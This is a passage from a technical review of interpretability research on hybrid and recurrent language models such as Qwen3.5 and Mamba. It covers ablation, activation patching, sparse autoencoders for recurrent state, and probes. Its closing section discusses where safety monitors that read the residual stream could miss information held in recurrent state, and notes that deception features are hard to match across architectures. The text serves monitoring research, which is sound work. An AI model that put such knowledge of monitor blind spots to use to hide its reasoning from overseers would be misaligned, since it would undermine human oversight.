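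Larger models are not always more robust to the removal of their Address blocks. Without these blocks, the 27-billion-parameter model still answers every question correctly, while the 35-billion-parameter model gets only about a third right. The larger model is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token. This may explain the difference, but the cause is uncertain because the comparison includes only one model of this kind.

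### Component ablation in two small hybrids

Borobia and colleagues used ordinary benchmarks instead of a lookup task. In both Qwen3.5-0.8B and Falcon-H1-0.5B, removing either the softmax attention or the recurrent component lowered MMLU to between 21% and 25%, which is about chance. In Qwen, removing the same number of randomly chosen layers did similar damage, so the drop is limited evidence that the model depends on either component in particular.

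The effects on perplexity were less even. In Falcon-H1, perplexity rose from 5.6 to 17.7 without attention and to 295 without the Mamba-2 paths. In Qwen, it reached 625 without the softmax layers and 268,337 without the linear-attention layers. Borobia and colleagues conclude that the recurrent component matters more for predicting ordinary text.

The Falcon-H1 result supports this better than the Qwen result does. Removing all of Qwen's linear-attention layers also removes layer 0, the layer responsible for the extreme trial in the random control, so its loss alone may account for much of the gap. Zeng and colleagues' replacement test suggests that losing layer 0 matters because the later layers can't use their input properly unless the first block re-encodes it.

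The two studies agree most closely on which layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B matter. When Borobia and colleagues skipped the layers one at a time, softmax layer 15 mattered most on MMLU and a science benchmark, followed by linear-attention layer 0. Zeng and colleagues independently identified layer 15 as the first reader and layer 0 as the critical layer of the Encode block in a model of the same size.

In Zeng and colleagues' test, removing any one layer of the Address block (layers 12 to 14) left retrieval accuracy at 0.90 or higher, while removing all three lowered it to 0.13. As one would expect from these results, Borobia and colleagues do not name these layers among the most damaging.

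In all these studies, hybrids needed softmax attention to look up earlier text. In the studies that also removed recurrent layers, the models needed those layers too. The main disagreement is over Michalak and Abreu's claim that retrieval depends "exclusively" on attention, which Zeng and colleagues' transplants contradict, at least for Qwen3.5 and Granite.

### What patching one site at a time can miss

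The Address block also shows the danger of testing components separately. In Qwen3.5-9B, transplanting any one of its three layers redirected none of the answers, while transplanting all three redirected 99%. The reason is an interaction, meaning that the effect of changing one component depends on the state of another. If Y is the model's score for the right answer, the interaction between components A and B is

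I = Y(both changed) − Y(only A changed) − Y(only B changed) + Y(neither changed)

Suppose either component can produce the answer by itself, so the score is 0 if both are removed and 10 otherwise. Removing either one alone has no effect, so both look useless. But the interaction is 0 − 10 − 10 + 10 = −10, while it would be zero if their effects added up.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the usual patching score combines a component's own effect with its interactions. This explains why backup heads in GPT-2 look unimportant until researchers remove the main heads, much as layers 23 and 27 become important in Qwen3.5-9B when the first reader fails. In GPT-2 small, ablating all 144 heads reduced the preference for the right name by less than ablating just the 26 heads of the known circuit, which adding up single-head scores would not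 predict.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, included Qwen3.5-9B in a study of which interactions single-site patching can detect. Their argument starts from the fact that a later site B recomputes its output when a researcher patches an earlier site A. Suppose each site's output is one number, a or b, both are normally 0, and B always recomputes to b = a/2. Now suppose the model's score contains the term

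a(b − a/2)

Patching A to 2 makes b equal 1, so the term is 2 × (1 − 1) = 0. Patching B to 3 leaves a at 0, so the term is also 0. Patching both makes the term 2 × (3 − 1) = 4. No amount of single-site data could therefore distinguish a model with this term from one without it.

Real connections are less exact, and single-site patching always picked up some trace of the interactions tested in 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. But in 171 runs, including 38 of the 42 on Qwen3.5-9B, patching both sites made the interaction predicted from the connection between them more than ten times as visible, in mean square, as patching one. In 180 runs, this advantage was larger than it was for 95% of random interactions.

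These figures measure how visible an interaction would be, not whether the model has one. Kadu and colleagues chose the analysis after inspecting the data, and they patched the outputs of attention blocks, not recurrent states. Their findings are a reason to distrust a null result from single-site patching on a hybrid, but they are not evidence of strong interactions in Qwen3.5-9B.

They measured an interaction directly only in GPT-2 small, between heads that suppress the repeated name and heads that copy the right one. Changing an earlier head altered the measured effect of a later head by 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, although the largest deviation within a run was typically 17.4%. Single-site patching omits two measurements that the direct test needs, one with both sites changed and one with the earlier site changed while the later site keeps its normal output.

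## Sparse autoencoders for Mamba and for recurrent state

Patching an activation can show whether a model depends on it, but not what information it contains. Researchers often look for that information with a sparse autoencoder, which represents each activation as a sum of a few learned parts. Most sparse autoencoders take the residual stream as input, but the matrix-shaped recurrent state of many current models needs a different design.

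### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

Let x be an activation vector. The autoencoder first computes a list of numbers from it, usually many more than x contains:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activation from these numbers:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts the vectors eᵢ and dᵢ and the offsets bᵢ to make this loss small across a large set of activations:

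loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second pushes most of the fᵢ to zero, so each activation uses only a few parts. Some newer versions drop the second term and instead keep only the k largest fᵢ.

Each of these parts, called a feature, consists of a direction dᵢ and a number fᵢ that measures how strongly the feature is present. Suppose x is (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two can rebuild x with strengths 3 and 4, for a total of 7. The third can rebuild it alone with a strength of 5, so the penalty favours using that single feature.

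Researchers name a feature afterwards by reading the texts in which it is most active. The name is an interpretation, and some features have no clear meaning.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release from Alibaba's Qwen team, includes residual-stream autoencoders for every layer of four Qwen3.5 hybrids. The team trained them with the same procedure it used for its Qwen3 Transformers. This is good evidence that the method runs on hybrids. The evidence that the features are equally useful there is weaker, because the release's toxicity classifier and both of its steering examples used Qwen3.

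### How similar the features are in Mamba and a Transformer

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, a Transformer trained on the same text collection. They trained a separate autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each of Mamba's 24 blocks and Pythia's 12.

To match features, they ran both models on a million tokens and recorded how active each feature was at each token. They matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature, in any layer, whose activity correlated most strongly with that of the Pythia feature.

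Features from two autoencoders trained on the same model would not match perfectly, because autoencoder training is partly random. The researchers therefore also matched Pythia's features with those from a second autoencoder trained on the same Pythia model, and with those from another training run of Pythia. The table gives the average of the best correlations.

| Pythia features matched with | Small models | 2.8-billion-parameter models |
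|---|---|---|
| A second autoencoder on the same Pythia | 0.806 | 0.878 |
| A separately trained Pythia | 0.725 | 0.847 |
| Mamba | 0.681 | 0.792 |

For the small models, switching to Mamba lowered the average by only 0.044 more than retraining Pythia did. A random autoencoder would average above 0.196 less than 1% of the time. Individual neurons matched much less well than features, averaging 0.291.

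The true gap may be slightly larger, because Mamba's 24 autoencoders provided twice as many candidates for each match as Pythia's 12. The result also depends on the recurrent model. Pythia's features had an average best correlation of 0.61 with features from a small RWKV model, but the average was only 0.49 when RWKV's features were matched to Pythia's.

The matched features also occurred at similar relative depths. For example, features in Pythia's fourth layer most often matched features around Mamba's eighth.

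Simple features, such as one that responds to a single punctuation mark, matched best across architectures. Two complex features can respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples, which lowers their correlation. Wang and colleagues therefore could not identify any feature as unique to one architecture. This matters for safety work because a feature for deception would probably be complex, and the comparison is least informative for complex features. The complexity scores came from GPT-4o and agreed only loosely with human ratings (R² of 0.29).

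*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, 2026) also found no systematic divergence between Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M. It did find Mamba features that mix unrelated formatting patterns, which Nagaraj attributes to the limited space in Mamba's state. This explanation is uncertain because the models also differ in size.

### Induction in a pretrained Mamba

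Wang and colleagues also studied induction, using patching instead of the learned features. The model reads a sequence of the form A B … A and should continue with B. They replaced the recurrent state just before the second A with one from a text containing a different B. Doing this in layer 17 lowered the score for B by 8 to 10 logits, whether the two As were 8 or 128 tokens apart. Patching layer 20, the next most important layer in most cases, lowered it by about 2 at most.

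The information entered layer 17's state at the token after B. Patching the input to the recurrence there lowered the score by 9 to 17 logits, while patching it at A or B had almost no effect. The short convolution had moved information from both tokens forward, since changing either token at the convolution's input also lowered the score sharply.

Arora and colleagues found the same one-token delay in small recall models, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found it in a larger pretrained Mamba. Wang and colleagues describe the mechanism as the same algorithm that a Transformer uses, although Mamba completes it within one layer.

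### What Gated DeltaNet writes to its state

Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, built an autoencoder for the recurrent state itself. The main target was Gated DeltaNet, the linear-attention layer in Qwen3.5. Each of its heads updates a matrix S at every token:

Sₜ = αₜ (I − βₜ kₜkₜᵀ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ kₜvₜᵀ

Here k is the token's key vector, v is its value vector, α is the retention factor, β sets the strength of the write, and I is the identity matrix. The term with kkᵀ erases part of what the state holds under that key. The last term is the new write, an outer product that multiplies every entry of k by every entry of v.

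Take k = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (5, 10), with β = 1 and an empty state. The write is

| | Value entry 1 (5) | Value entry 2 (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Key entry 1 (0.6) | 3 | 6 |
| Key entry 2 (0.8) | 4 | 8 |

A later token reads the state with a query q by computing Sᵀq, the sum of the rows of S weighted by the entries of q. The query (0.6, 0.8) matches the key and returns 0.6 × (3, 6) + 0.8 × (4, 8) = (5, 10), the stored value. The query (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to the key and returns (0, 0).

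If the next token writes the value (1, 0) under the same key, with α and β both 1, the erasing term first clears the old entry. The matching query then returns (1, 0). Without the erasing term, the query would return the sum of the old and new values, (6, 10).

Each token's write to the recurrent state is an outer product of a key and a value, so its rows are all multiples of the same vector. A feature from the residual stream can't replace such a write because it is a single vector with no separate key and value. A researcher could instead flatten the 128 × 128 state into 16,384 numbers and train an ordinary autoencoder on those, but its features can correspond to any matrix, including ones that no single token could have written. In a 2 × 2 state, for example, no single token could write the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1).

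Young therefore required each learned part, or atom, to be an outer product of two vectors, p and r, so that an atom takes 256 numbers instead of 16,384. The autoencoder learned 2,048 atoms for one head and used up to 32 of them to rebuild each state. Only 316 of the atoms were ever active on held-out text.

### Replacing a write with a learned atom

Young tested whether an atom can replace a real write by removing the model's own write at a token, inserting the most active atom at the strength the autoencoder gave it, and letting the model continue. For comparison, one run left the write out and another replaced it with a random atom of the same strength. Young used KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions, to measure how far each run's next-token predictions moved from the original ones.

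| Site | Learned atom | Write deleted | Random atom | Atom closer than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |
| Mamba-2-370M, layer 24 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 88.1% |

The middle columns are medians. Across the three Qwen sites, the atom beat deletion at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. The average over the 15 active heads of layer 9 was 89.3%, so the result did not depend on choosing a favorable head.

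Doing better than deletion is a weak test, however. Judging by the medians, the atom undid about 63% of the damage from deletion in layer 9, but less than 30% in layers 1 and 17. The sizes of these effects are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, where deleting every write at which one large group of atoms was active raised the loss by only 0.005 bits per token.

The test also doesn't show that an atom reproduces the write it replaces. Atoms that clearly resembled the model's writes beat deletion 91.4% of the time, and atoms with almost no resemblance beat it 89.0% of the time. Even atoms pointing slightly away from the writes beat deletion at 91.5% of positions. The atoms evidently supply something useful to later layers, but it may be something the state usually contains rather than the content of that token's write.

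The matrix shape also mattered less than one would expect from the argument for it. Young trained an ordinary autoencoder on the flattened Qwen state and reduced its output to the closest outer product. In layer 9, this did as well as the specially designed atoms (91.36% against 91.25%). In Mamba-2, the specially designed atoms did better, at 82.85% against 76.30% in an earlier run. Those atoms were diagonal because Young treats Mamba-2's write as diagonal. But Mamba-2's actual recurrence also writes an outer product, of B and the input x, so the comparison between architectures may not isolate the type of write.

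### Predicting the effect on the next token

If an atom really works like a write, its effect on the output should be predictable. Suppose a researcher adds an atom of strength ε to the state, and a later token reads it with the query q. Young approximates the change in a candidate token's logit as

change ≈ ε · G · (p · q) · (r · u)

G is the product of the retention factors since the atom entered the state. The next factor measures how well the query matches the atom's key part, and the last measures how far its value part points in the direction u that raises the candidate's score. With ε = 1, three retention factors of 0.9 (so G = 0.9³ = 0.729), a key match of 0.5 and a value match of 2, the predicted change is 0.729 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.729.

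The formula assumes that later tokens erase little of the atom and that later layers change its effect in a simple way. In layer 9 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the formula fitted the measured changes with a median R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

That figure overstates how well the formula predicts. Young describes the formula in the main text as having no fitted parameters, but says in the appendix that G was fitted to the measurements. In a harder test, Young used the formula to choose a direction that would promote a given token, then wrote it into the state at one position. The logit moved in the predicted direction in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the formula predicted the size of the change poorly, with an R² of −0.06.

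Larger edits could change the generated text. Young wrote the chosen direction at three consecutive positions, each at three times the strength of a normal write. Tokens the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th then appeared in all 300 continuations, up from a third. Tokens from three other groups, most of them ranked far lower, never appeared. Young believes this is the first steering of its kind in a recurrent layer, although Paulo and colleagues had already steered Mamba and RWKV by editing their states.

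### Where WriteSAE failed

At the site tested in Qwen3.5-4B, the atom beat deletion at 48% of 600 positions, no better than chance. This autoencoder reconstructed its states more accurately than the one for the smaller model, so poor reconstruction wasn't the cause. Doing well on the training objective therefore doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder will pass the more important comparison with deletion. The site is a single head, and the model has 768 recurrent heads according to *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026), so other heads might do better. In a different layer of the same model, amplifying features linked to sentence boundaries cut line breaks in the output by a third.

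Two other architectures also gave chance-level results, 45.3% in RWKV-7 and 48.3% in DeltaNet. DeltaNet's result was at chance even though its best-aligned atoms pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the model's writes, with a median cosine similarity of 0.997.

The logit formula failed on Mamba-2 (R² of −0.07) and on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model (R² of −0.05). Steering Mamba-2 with the formula had no effect in 3,600 trials.

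The features also changed when Young retrained the autoencoder with a different random seed. Fewer than 1% of atoms had a close match, though the proportions of the different kinds of atom stayed similar. An evaluator can still save one autoencoder and reuse it, but would need more evidence to claim that a particular atom is part of the model rather than a product of one autoencoder training run.

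### Is the residual stream enough?

The layer computes every write to its state from the residual stream, so a complete record of the stream at all earlier tokens would determine the state. Most monitors read the stream only at the current token, or average it over tokens, so they could miss something the model has stored but isn't using yet.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, tested this by fitting Jacobian lenses to both places. Their tasks involve a concept that the model needs but the prompt doesn't name, such as Seattle in a question about the Space Needle. A lens scores 1 if it always ranks the concept first in at least one layer, and 0 if it never ranks it in the top 100. These are the results for a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2:

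| Task | Residual stream | Recurrent state | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Translation | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Arithmetic | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Spelling correction | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |

Shuffling the state's entries before applying the lens lowered the score on two-step questions to 0.021, so the state's size alone doesn't explain its advantage. In Mamba-1 and two versions of Mamba-3, adding the state to the residual reading also improved results on at least five of the six tasks.

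The state was especially informative about earlier text. After Mamba-2 read a list of 80 words, an average of 6.7 of them still appeared in the state lens's top five predictions in at least one layer, and the residual lens added at most about 0.5. In the Space Needle question, Seattle dropped out of the residual lens's top 100 in every layer while the model read "its northern border", but it remained the state lens's top prediction in one layer. But in a question about the emerald birthstone, "May" became visible in the residual stream and never in the state.

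Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, found a case in which a monitor could reach different conclusions from the residual stream and the recurrent state. They told two large Mamba-2 models which name to look for and then gave them a phonebook. A probe on the residual stream could distinguish the right entry from the others after about ten layers. But the step size reflected this distinction only several layers later, often after the layers that mattered most for storing the entry.

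A residual probe could thus show that the model had recognised an entry that it would later fail to recall. Probes on the state tracked this failure better, because their accuracy rose with the model's when the researchers flagged the right entry. The step sizes also had a causal role, since copying them from the flagged text to the unflagged text, at only the ten digits of the number, raised accuracy almost to the flagged level.

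The strongest evidence on the other side comes from an ablation by Wang and Reid, who removed up to ten of the most readable directions from the state at each token in the middle half of Mamba-2's layers. All 37 answers that had been correct stayed correct, but only 22 did when they removed directions chosen the same way from the residual stream. The model may therefore not use the information a lens can read in the state. However, each layer's state has about 655,000 numbers, so removing ten directions could easily leave other copies of the same information.

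Other edits also show that the state can control the output, as Zeng and colleagues' transplants showed for retrieval in Qwen3.5. Pushing Mamba-2's state towards a chosen word put that word among the top five predictions in 258 of 335 trials, while pushing it in random directions never did. Getting a model to reason with the new concept was much harder. On two-step questions, steering Mamba-3's state produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, and in none when the researchers also steered the residual stream.

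The residual stream is the better place to start when monitoring properties of the current request or action, such as harmfulness or deception. It is about 256 times smaller per layer than the state in this Mamba-2, and probes on it already work well on hybrids. There is good reason to read the state too if the monitor must detect information the model is carrying forward, such as an instruction it hasn't yet acted on. None of the experiments on the state tested a safety property, so it is unknown how many real failures this would catch. Lenses and linear probes currently have better support for reading the state than WriteSAE, which has passed its main test only in small models.
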